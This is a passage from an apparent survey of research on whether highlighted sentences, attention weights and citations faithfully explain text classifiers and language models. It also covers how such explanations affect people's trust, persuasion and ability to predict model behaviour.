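Their own results fit this conclusion. Gradients and LIME picked out more comprehensive sets of words than attention did on both tasks in the table above. On film reviews, though, attention agreed best with the words people had marked as rationales, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for a random ranking. So a display based on attention may look more sensible than one based on LIME while leaving out more of what the model used.

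The mixing objection doesn't apply to the attention network of Zhang and colleagues, because the vector xⱼ comes only from sentence j. But αⱼ is still only one of the two factors in a sentence's contribution, so ranking sentences by the product αⱼ(w·xⱼ) would describe the decision better. A network that runs BERT over the full document before weighting its sentences has both problems.

More recent evidence is mixed. In the legal study of 2026, attention weights scored 0.26 for sufficiency and 0.42 for comprehensiveness, no better than random selection. Yet they did best under retraining, and also when Namazov and colleagues measured how well LEGAL-BERT could classify cases from the selected text alone. Its F1 score was 0.73, close to the 0.77 it reached on full texts. The F1 and sufficiency results differ because F1 reflects only whether the label is right, whereas the sufficiency score also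 reflects a loss of confidence. Attention can apparently find text that supports the right label without finding the text that made the model as confident as it was. That is a reason to check attention-based selections by deletion before presenting them as the model's reasons.

### What a select-then-predict model leaves unexplained

DeYoung and colleagues treat select-then-predict models as faithful by construction because the predictor sees only the selected text, so they don't run the two deletion measures on them. But the selector reads the whole text. Suppose it has learned to pass on the harshest sentence in a review if the review contains the word "sequel", and the kindest sentence otherwise. Given a review containing that word, the predictor receives a harsh sentence and labels it "negative". The highlight correctly shows the reader which sentence the predictor relied on, but not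 that the selector chose it because of the word "sequel". Without that word, the selector would have passed on a different sentence, and the label might have been "positive".

Joint training does not prevent this, because it rewards any division of work between the two components that gets the labels right. On ERASER's fact-checking task, a model of the kind that Lei and colleagues designed, trained without human rationales, reached an F1 score of 0.718. The overlap between its selections and the evidence that people had marked was zero to three decimal places. Adding human rationales to the training raised the overlap to 0.234 but barely changed the F1 score, which was 0.719.

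A researcher can test the selector, as they would any other model, by editing the sentences it did not select and checking whether its choice changes. In the example above, deleting "sequel" from an unselected sentence would expose the problem.

### Do two trainings lead to the same sentences?

Neural networks start training from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce classifiers that agree on nearly every label but differ internally. Zafar and colleagues used this to test explanations without relying on people's judgement. They used four models (BERT, its close relative RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and three collections of text (film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles), which gave 12 combinations.

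For each text they took the top 25% of units, either words or sentences, under two different models. They then calculated the overlap, which is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They made two comparisons:

- **Two trained models.** The models differ only in their random starting values. If they make the same predictions, their explanations should be similar, so a high overlap is good.
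- **A trained and an untrained model.** The untrained model has random numbers in its final layers. An explanation that stays the same can't have much to do with what those layers learned, so a low overlap is good.

With SHAP, the two trained models' top sentences overlapped more than their top words in 8 of 12 cases. For BERT on film reviews, the two lists of top sentences were identical in 53% of the texts, while the lists of top words never were. The exceptions were the four models on Wikipedia articles, where words overlapped more, by 4 to 25 percentage points. In the comparison with an untrained model, sentences did better in 10 of 12 cases, including all four on Wikipedia.

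Zafar and colleagues repeated the tests with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a neutral one to the real text. Sentences again agreed better than words between trained models in most cases. But the other result did not hold, as words separated the trained model from the untrained one better than sentences did in 10 of 12 cases.

Film reviews in this collection average 10 sentences and 232 words, so sentences may agree more than words simply because there are fewer of them. Comparing random picks partly shows whether this is so. In a text of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences. Two random picks of two sentences match exactly about 4% of the time and have nothing in common 54% of the time. Two random picks of 58 words out of 232 almost never match exactly or have nothing in common, and their overlap is nearly always close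 to 14%.

The two trained models chose identical sentence lists in 53% of cases, far more often than chance would produce, so they do agree. Their word lists never matched exactly, but that is only weak evidence of disagreement, because two lists of 58 words would rarely be identical.

The comparison with an untrained model is more doubtful. Low overlap counts as success in this test, and Zafar and colleagues compare medians. For random picks from eight sentences, the median overlap is 0, against about 14% for words, so sentences would do about 14 points better even if every ranking were random. On medical abstracts, which average eight sentences, sentences did at most 17 points better than words. The Wikipedia results are better evidence for sentences than any of the results on short texts, because the articles average 117 sentences, enough to remove this built-in advantage, and sentences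 still did 6 to 44 points better.

Having fewer units also makes SHAP's results more stable, mostly because the calculation is smaller. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text with the same model, and the top sentences varied less between runs than the top words in all 12 cases. For a text with ten sentences, their settings called for 2,068 model runs, but ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets, which left little room for random sampling to change the results. With the indirect method, which adds up word values, sentences were less stable than words in 8 of 12 cases.

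An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. A rule that always highlighted the first two sentences would score 100% between two trained models. It would fail the comparison with the untrained model because it would highlight the same sentences there too, so both comparisons are necessary. Disagreement between two trained models does not prove that an explanation is wrong, because the models may rely on different sentences to reach the same label. Highlights therefore describe one particular trained model and may change when the developers retrain it.

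### Passages that language models cite

Language models can name their own supporting passages, and researchers have studied this mostly in question answering. A search program finds several passages, and the model writes an answer with a citation after each claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim, and faithful if the passage also influenced the claim. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that fits, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation.

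In one test, researchers took a few words from the model's answer, added them to a different passage and asked the question again. The added words gave that passage no real evidence, so the citation should not have moved. Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when the search had found it but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

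Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control condition in which they planted nothing. The results undermine figures like the 55%, because a model that already cited a passage for another claim kept citing it in every control run. When the model had not already cited the passage, the control rate was practically zero, so any movement of the citation was due to the planted words.

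In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the answer stayed the same, but the model cited the summary instead. This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set about web pages. These rates are far below the 57% in Wallat and colleagues' study, probably because that study used a different model and counted only cases in which the copied words appeared again in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better than the original.

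A citation that moves shows that a few matching words can change what the model cites, but not where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested that directly in *Cited but Unused* by changing a fact, usually a date, in every passage that contained it and asking the question again. If the model gives the changed fact, it has used the passages, and if it gives the original, it has used its memory. Because they replaced text instead of deleting it, the passages still read normally.

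Most answers followed the passages. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered from memory in 1.2% of the decidable cases, compared with 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rates depend on how believable the false date is. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% when the date was off by two to five years and 17.6% when it was off by more than a century. About a quarter of the same model's answers included both dates and a comment that the source seemed wrong. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the results may differ for the largest ones.

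The more worrying result for readers is that the citations did not show which answers came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. An automatic check of whether the cited passage supported the claim separated the two kinds of answer no better than chance, even though the cited passage now contained a different date.

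Tests that remove text do somewhat better. *SelfCite* (2025) uses them to train a model to cite, with a reward that combines comprehensiveness and sufficiency in terms of log probabilities. If C is the full text, E the cited sentences and r the model's statement, the two parts are:

[log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)] + [log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)]

The term log p(r | C) cancels, which leaves log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E). In the three-sentence review, if the statement "negative" has probability 0.9 when A or B is present and 0.2 when neither is, citing A alone gives a reward of log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0. Citing both A and B gives log 0.9 − log 0.2, or about 1.5. The reward is therefore higher for complete evidence than for a single sufficient sentence.

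Such scores are still a weak guide to whether an answer came from memory. Abbas and colleagues rated methods for detecting this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores based on removing passages, including rewards like the one in *SelfCite*, averaged between 0.59 and 0.67. The best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word itself with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. They conclude that even this method mainly shows what the model already knew rather than what it used.

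Factual questions are an unusually hard case for citations because the model may have already learned the answer. It can't have learned the label of a review it has never seen, but the planting test would still be easy to apply to reviews. A researcher could copy a few words from the quoted sentence into the plot summary and see whether the model then quotes the plot summary as its reason for "negative".

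Citations can also miss passages that did influence an answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that human annotators had marked as evidence. When the researchers removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, one of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations. This is only one example, and some of the changes may have affected only the citations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) has a larger sample but examines written reasoning instead of citations. It tested 1,303 removals of single news articles from a forecasting model's input. Changes in the forecast were only weakly related to changes in the stated reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.215,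 where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The study compared the reasoning by overlap in words and characters, so it could have missed a change of argument in similar wording.

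## Do people find the chosen sentences convincing, and is that a good sign?

Deletion tests need only a model and a document, so they can't show how an explanation looks to a reader. Strout and colleagues argued that people should judge explanations because explanations exist to help people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare the top three sentences chosen by the attention network with the top three chosen by the network trained on human rationales.

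Workers chose the display that better supported the review's label, or answered "equal", and gave a short reason. Strout and colleagues discarded all other answers from workers who failed a control question with a known answer. Two of the remaining workers had to agree on a verdict. Three workers were enough for more than 90% of the reviews, and a fourth settled the rest.

In a second comparison, the attention network's sentences competed with three sentences picked at random. The results for the 166 reviews were:

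| Comparison | First set better | Second set better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on rationales vs. attention | 43.5% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| Attention vs. random | 57.2% | 15.7% | 27.1% |

The first row amounts to about 72 reviews against 34, with 60 ties. If workers had no preference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries. But the result depends on one trained copy of each network, the most accurate of several that Strout and colleagues trained. Retraining can change which sentences rank highest, so another pair of copies might have produced a different margin.

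The overlap between the displays helps explain the ties. The two networks' lists shared one sentence in 43.1% of reviews, two in 22.2%, and none in a third. So in about two thirds of reviews, workers were comparing displays that differed by at most two sentences. The lists overlapped far more than chance would produce, since two random picks of three sentences from 32 share two or more less than 2% of the time.

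The second row supports attention less than it appears to, because attention's sentences failed to beat random ones in 43% of the reviews. Random sentences are a fairly strong baseline here. People marked about eight of the 32 sentences as support, so three random ones have a 59% chance of including at least one of those.

### What the workers were judging

The sample task page that Strout and colleagues reprint never mentions a classifier. It presents the label as the review's "classification" and defines a positive review as one whose author thought highly of the film. Workers could have answered the same way if a person had assigned the label. They were judging how well the chosen sentences supported a label already known to be right, which requires understanding the review but not the model.

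For one favourable review, the rationale-trained network picked out remarks calling the performances "absolutely breathtaking" and some touches of the filmmaking outstanding. The attention network's top two sentences described the limits that New York society placed on a character called Archer and a marriage between two prestigious families. Both networks also chose a sentence praising the supporting cast. Readers would probably say the rationale-trained network's sentences better support the label "positive".

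The rationale-trained network also had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from passages that people marked as support for a label, and the workers were also judging support for a label. Its win shows that this training carries over to new reviews, which is useful if the aim is to produce displays that people like.

The sentence about Archer may still more accurately show what the attention network used. Perhaps the network had learned that words about society and family are common in reviews of prestigious dramas, which critics tend to praise. A developer would want to see that shortcut. Alternatively, the sentence might have had a large attention weight but hardly any effect on the score, because the weight is only one of the two factors in a sentence's contribution. The workers would probably have voted the same way in both cases. Strout and colleagues could have distinguished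 the cases by deleting the sentence and running the network again, but they did not do this.

### Reviews that both networks got wrong

Strout and colleagues also looked at the reviews that both networks had misclassified, which must have been few. The reported accuracies imply that the attention network misclassified 23 of the 200 test reviews and the other network 20. Both networks classified 166 reviews correctly. If the accuracies and the count of 166 come from the same trained copies of the networks, the 43 errors fell on the remaining 34 reviews, so both networks were wrong on nine.

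On these reviews, the rationale-trained network tended to show sentences that supported the wrong label, while the attention network showed more sentences that supported the right one. Strout and colleagues say the sample is too small to be conclusive. They ask whether an explanation should give the best support for a decision or raise doubts about it.

An explanation that supports a wrong label isn't necessarily faulty. If a network labels a favourable review negative because the review opens with a page of complaints, a faithful display has to contain complaints. But the reader sees the same kind of display for a correct label, so the network that workers preferred on the 166 correct reviews may be the one that makes errors look more reasonable. Verification studies can test whether readers catch such errors.

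### How good a yardstick are human rationales?

An easier way to predict what people will find convincing is to measure how much a model's selection overlaps with a human one. This assumes that different people select much the same text. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) asked 332 people to label ten film reviews each and select the words and phrases that supported their labels. Participants agreed almost unanimously on the labels but much less on which text supported them.

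Their selections also depended on how the researchers asked. Sullivan and colleagues varied the instructions, the selection task and the interface. People often selected about 12% of the text, but selected less if they could not drag the mouse across several words at once. Redesigning the annotation page could therefore change a classifier's overlap score. Small differences in overlap between two explanation methods probably deserve little attention unless several annotators marked each document.

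A rationale that satisfies people may not be enough for a model. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests on human rationales from six datasets, including the film reviews that Strout and colleagues used. They tested four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. They defined sufficiency as 1 minus the loss in score, so higher values are better.

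RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests (which combine many simple decision trees) on five of the six datasets. Human rationales had a comprehensiveness between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa, so removing the text people had marked left much of the model's score intact.

Some of the low scores come from incomplete annotations. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the marked evidence omitted the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In another case, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one, so removing the marked attack changed the score by just 0.001. Other low scores come from the model. A person can see that "sits" contradicts "laying", but the classifier did not infer this from the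 marked words alone, and sufficiency was 0.002.

Carton and colleagues also found high scores that meant nothing. Their classifier for personal attacks predicted "no attack" when it received a blank comment. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", the annotator had nothing to mark, and this empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency. They corrected for such cases by comparing each rationale with an empty one:

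normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty rationale)

For the harmless comment, this is (0.971 − 0.971) / (1 − 0.971) = 0, which makes sense. After the correction, the rationales for "no attack" were barely more informative than a blank.

This weakens the case for treating agreement with people as a sign of a good explanation, because a method that reproduced human rationales perfectly would still omit some of what RoBERTa used.

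Selecting words much as a person would may also no longer distinguish one method from another. *Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales*, a 2025 thesis, compared words people had selected from tweets about disasters with words a language model had selected. It reports no significant difference in trust or distrust between the two groups of readers, 211 people in total. Both groups thought the selected words fitted the label fairly well and rated their usefulness as medium. A sample of that size could miss a small difference, but the participants showed no strong preference for the human selections.

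### Does an untruthful explanation cost a system its users' trust?

If untruthful highlights made people trust a classifier less, people would have some indirect protection against them. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert tested whether this happens, using highlighted words in tweets, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019). They drew partly on a 1978 psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one. The effect disappeared when complying had more serious consequences.

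Papenmeier and colleagues recruited 327 people and analysed 286 complete responses. Participants played a social media administrator who had to identify offensive tweets. They first labelled 15 tweets on their own. They then labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar", which were actually the same ones, with a classifier's decision shown. Each person saw one of nine versions of the system, one for each combination of three classifiers and three kinds of explanation.

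The best classifier was a convolutional network with 97% accuracy. The middle one was a deliberately coarsened logistic regression with 76%. The worst was also a convolutional network, but it was trained on reversed labels and was right only 3% of the time. The system highlighted four words that had influenced the decision, four random words, or nothing. In a check on the highlights, the four influential words alone gave the original label in 97% to 100% of the test tweets, compared with 72% to 77% for four random words.

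The last column of the table shows how often people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, as a share of the times they could have. Higher scores mean more trust and more perceived understanding.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Perceived understanding | Followed the classifier into an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | True | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.17 |
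| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| 76% | True | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| 3% | True | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.09 |

Accuracy had the largest effect on how much people said they trusted the classifier. Every version of the 97% accurate classifier got higher trust ratings than every version of the 76% accurate one, and all of those got higher ratings than the 3% accurate classifier. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues also found that accuracy raised trust, in an experiment where people estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust in that study, though they raised it in some conditions.

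Whether highlights were true or random clearly affected stated trust only for the middle classifier, where random highlights lowered it from 2.6 to 2.2. With the best classifier, people trusted the version without highlights most and did not distinguish between true and random ones. True highlights never raised stated trust above the level without highlights, nor did they noticeably improve people's sense that they understood the system.

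With the best classifier, people who saw true highlights were the most willing to follow a wrong label (0.36), and people who saw no highlights were the least willing (0.06), although the group without highlights had stated more trust. If this result is real, it is uncomfortable, because the truthful explanation led people into the most errors.

The evidence for this is weak, however. Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, the thesis from which the paper came, notes that each participant had at most one chance to follow the best classifier into an error. With about 32 people per version, the gap between 0.36 and 0.06 amounts to roughly twelve people against two, or fewer, because the analysis left out anyone who had no such chance. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous and highly variable.

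The experiment also did not test explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful, which is the case that matters most for selected sentences. The random words were unfaithful, but they also looked like nonsense, so the loss of trust in the middle classifier could be a reaction to their appearance. Papenmeier and colleagues say that future research should test this case. For example, a harsh sentence from a film review may have played no part in the label "negative", and readers could not tell this from the sentence itself.

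They conclude that explanations did not mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. That may be because fluent English speakers can usually tell whether a tweet is offensive, so they notice within a few tweets when a classifier is wrong almost every time. The same may not hold for a document that the reader can't judge independently.

### Sentences chosen to persuade

A stricter test of convincingness is to choose sentences that are meant to persuade, even when the answer they support is wrong. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) did this with multiple-choice reading exams for Chinese students of English, taken from two collections, RACE (articles and stories, four options per question) and DREAM (dialogues, three options).

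Their method needs a judge, a model trained to answer the questions. For a given answer, the program shows the judge each sentence of the passage by itself and keeps the one for which the judge gives that answer the highest probability. This finds the sentence that best supports the answer on its own, whether or not the judge would have chosen that answer after reading the whole passage. A second version trains another model to predict the judge's response and uses those predictions to pick sentences.

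People then saw the question, the options and one selected sentence, without the rest of the passage. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they chose the answer the sentence was supposed to support. The judge model was BERT.

| Who chose the sentence | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no sentence shown) | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
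| People | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search for the judge's favourite | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Model that predicts the judge | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

On RACE, showing people one well-chosen, genuine sentence nearly doubled the share who picked a wrong answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%. Sentences supporting right answers were more persuasive. They raised the share of people choosing those answers by 22 points on RACE, compared with 15 for wrong answers, and by 34 points on DREAM, compared with 8. But the automatic methods were about as good as people at finding support for wrong answers.

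This is directly relevant to selected-sentence explanations, which usually show support only for the predicted label. When that label is wrong, the reader is in the same position as the people in the wrong-answer columns. A selection method can probably find more support for a wrong label in a film review with both praise and complaints than in an exam passage.

The last two rows also show that sentences more faithful to the judge can be less persuasive to people. The search finds the sentences that move the judge most, yet on RACE people found them less convincing than the sentences from the model that only predicts the judge. Perez and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes picks a sentence that sways the judge because of some quirk, and that such quirks are hard for a second model to predict. On DREAM, the two methods did about equally well overall, perhaps because DREAM has much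 less training data.

### Showing the evidence for every answer

Perez and colleagues also tried a fairer display, which showed people the sentences selected for each answer all together. On RACE, people read an average of 3.3 sentences instead of 18.2 and answered 73.2% of the questions correctly with the best selection methods. The weakest automatic selection for the answers gave 65.7%. People who read the full passage got 82.3%, and those who saw only the question and options got 52.5%. On DREAM, people got 83.8% with the best method and 93.0% with the full passage.

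Two of the simplest methods, which pick sentences whose words resemble those in an answer, did best on RACE. When used to answer the questions, they were right only 30% to 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The larger of the two BERT judges was right 69.4% of the time, but its sentences helped people slightly less (72.4%). So a program that can hardly answer a question can still pick sentences that are good evidence for a reader, and we can learn little from their usefulness about how any particular model decides.

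Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people select the evidence and made the task harder. The passages were mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen professional writers each received one answer to defend, right or wrong, then selected one to three extracts to support it and wrote a short argument. They earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, and it was five times larger for a wrong answer, so they had good reason to mislead.

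The 194 readers, all Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds to choose between a right and a wrong answer. All could look at the passage. Some also got the extracts for both answers, and others got the extracts and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues split the accuracy figures by type of wrong answer: those that people in a hurry often chose, those that people who had read the whole passage found the most tempting, and those that were both.

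| Wrong answer tempting to | Passage only | With extracts | With extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| People in a hurry | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who had read everything | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Extracts for both answers raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, even though half of them came from writers defending a wrong answer. The median time also fell, from 69 seconds to 54. The arguments did not help, and accuracy was slightly lower with them. In a later survey of 91 workers, those who said they had read the extracts were more accurate than those who said they had not, but whether they read the arguments made no significant difference.

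The same team (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added a round of counter-arguments between the writers in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They found that people performed about the same with or without the arguments.

In the first study, each additional extract made readers 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it accompanied, compared with how often people chose that answer from the passage alone. When the page also included arguments, the effect was 4.2 points. Parrish and colleagues don't separate the effect for right and wrong answers, so better evidence may explain part of it. If the number of extracts itself persuades people, a classifier that always shows three sentences for its label and none against it will make people more likely to accept that label, whether or not it is right.

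### Citations in language models' answers

Citations similarly make chatbot answers more convincing to users. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 in March 2024, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that matched the answer, while others got links that the website had picked at random from the results for earlier participants' questions.

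GPT-4 wrote the answer first, and the website then searched Google for pages relevant to it, so even the matching links had no influence on the answer. In the terms of the citation research discussed earlier, these citations could be correct but not faithful. Ding and colleagues report that people still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although they trusted random links less than matching ones. Five citations did not increase trust more than one.

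Few participants checked the citations. Ding and colleagues counted a check when a participant moved the mouse over a link's number, which displayed its address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, and 58% of those who had citations never did it. The benefit of citations disappeared when people checked a random link. Those answers got an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

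Answers whose citations people had checked also generally got lower ratings. Ding and colleagues suggest that people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it, so this result doesn't show that checking reduces trust. When they compared zero, one and five citations, they treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, so the evidence for an effect is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

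A highlighted sentence is easier to check than a link because it is already on the screen in its original context. Readers can see right away whether it relates to the label, but they still have to read the rest of the document to find out whether there is also strong evidence for the other label.

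## Do they help people predict what the model will do?

A reader can find a highlighted sentence convincing without learning anything about the classifier that selected it. Simulation tests look for that learning by comparing how well people predict the classifier's output with and without explanations:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Someone who gets 20 of 32 predictions right before studying explanations and 23 afterwards has improved by 9.4 percentage points. Part of that improvement could come from practice, so some researchers instead compare two groups and show explanations to only one.

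Counterfactual simulation asks people to predict what the model will do with a changed version of a document. This is closer than forward simulation to what people usually mean by knowing why the model chose a label, because someone who knows the reason should also know which edits would change the label.

### One highlight, two classifiers

As a hypothetical example, two classifiers each give points to the three sentences in a film review and label the review negative if the total is above zero.

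| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The jokes are painfully obvious." | +3 | +3 |
| "The lead actor looks bored." | +2 | +0.5 |
| "The photography is lovely." | −1 | −1 |
| Total and label | 4, negative | 2.5, negative |
| Total and label without the first sentence | 1, negative | −0.5, positive |

If only one sentence can be highlighted, both classifiers highlight the one about the jokes. A reader who sees it will guess the label "negative" and be right both times. But deleting that sentence changes the label only under classifier 2. The reader sees the same display for both classifiers, so she can only guess whether the label will change. If she takes the highlight to mean "this is the reason", she will probably expect it to change, which is wrong for classifier 1.

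Showing the points would solve this problem, because the reader could subtract 3 from 4. It would not help if the edit instead replaced the sentence with "The jokes are gentle." To predict that label, the reader needs to know how the classifier treats words that were not in the original review, and she can learn that only from other examples or a general description of the classifier.

### Explanations that give away the label

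A reader can guess "negative" from the sentence about the jokes without knowing anything about the classifier. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* and propose a correction for it. They studied free-text explanations. In one example, a model has to choose what runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. It picks "exhaustion" and explains that such runners are "likely to be exhausted", which mostly restates the answer.

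Their correction uses a second model as the predictor. If the predictor can name the first model's output from the explanation alone, without the question, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

adjusted gain = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5 points. The ordinary gain is 29 points, but the adjusted gain is 20 because it gives the two groups equal weight. Leakage is common even in good explanations. By this test, about 85% of the explanations people wrote for one set of questions leaked, and about 97% for another. Hase and colleagues therefore don't treat leakage as a fault in itself.

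Researchers disagree about whether extracts from the input can leak the model's label. Sun trains a model to predict another model's outputs and also gives it the selected pieces of new inputs, on the grounds that they add no information. But if a review contains as much praise as complaint and the display shows only complaints, a reader can infer from the selection that the model labeled the review negative. The forward test of Hase and Bansal avoids this problem because people make their predictions on inputs shown without explanations.

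### Five formats on text and tables

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of simulation with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One task used single-sentence film reviews and a recurrent neural network (an older design that reads a text word by word) with 81% accuracy. In the other, a small neural network used people's age, education, work and other details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

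Each student saw one of five formats:

- LIME listed five words or facts with their weights, plus a starting value and the total.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the label almost certain.
- The prototype format showed the most similar example from a small stored set, with up to six important words. It came from a separate classifier that labels inputs by their similarity to such examples.
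- The decision boundary format changed the input one step at a time until the label changed.
- The composite format combined the other four.

In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its true label, the model's label and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's label for the edited version, first without an explanation of the model's original label and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose edits that left the model's label unchanged half the time, so always repeating the original label would score 50%.

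The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The first two columns of results combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Format | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
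| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tables and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would likely produce about one such result even if no format worked. On text, where students started from 62.7%, no format produced a clear gain. But the intervals are wide, so a real improvement of five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

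If anything, the design probably favoured the explanations. In the forward test, no group restudied the 16 training examples without explanations, so any benefit from restudying would be credited to the explanations. But students could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

One of the failures resembles the case of the two classifiers. The network labelled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary" and the ending became "vibrant with devoid events", and the label changed to negative. Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". That word may be enough for a positive label, but the explanation doesn't show what happens without it. LIME started from 0.91 and gave its five words weights smaller than 0.04, so a student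 who trusted the numbers would have expected the label to stay the same however those words were edited. After seeing explanations, students gave the right answer in only 7 of 13 cases.

The edited review is also hardly English, because a program made it by swapping words for similar ones. Hase and Bansal defend using such inputs because the model will respond to them in some way. But a person who could predict the model's response to ordinary reviews might reasonably fail to predict its response to this one.

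### Editing reviews to change the label

Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people make the edits themselves. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) had participants do this with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right about 60% of the time on this task, whereas a logistic regression was right 87.8% of the time and a BERT classifier 89.8%. Participants therefore couldn't predict a classifier's label by judging the review themselves, as they often can with film reviews.

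The 173 crowd workers each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For every review they guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence or change its label. They could see the confidence change as they typed. They were not allowed to change the guest's experience, so they could shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add a rude receptionist. Highlights appeared only in training, after the guess, and a test review followed every two training reviews so that people had less to remember.

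The groups differed in what they saw during training. For the logistic regression, one group saw highlights based on the model's word weights. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. Two more groups saw highlights based on the word weights of a "student" model, a linear classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT's labels on 13,700 other hotel reviews. One of these two groups also saw lists of the 20 words most strongly associated with each label in the student model.

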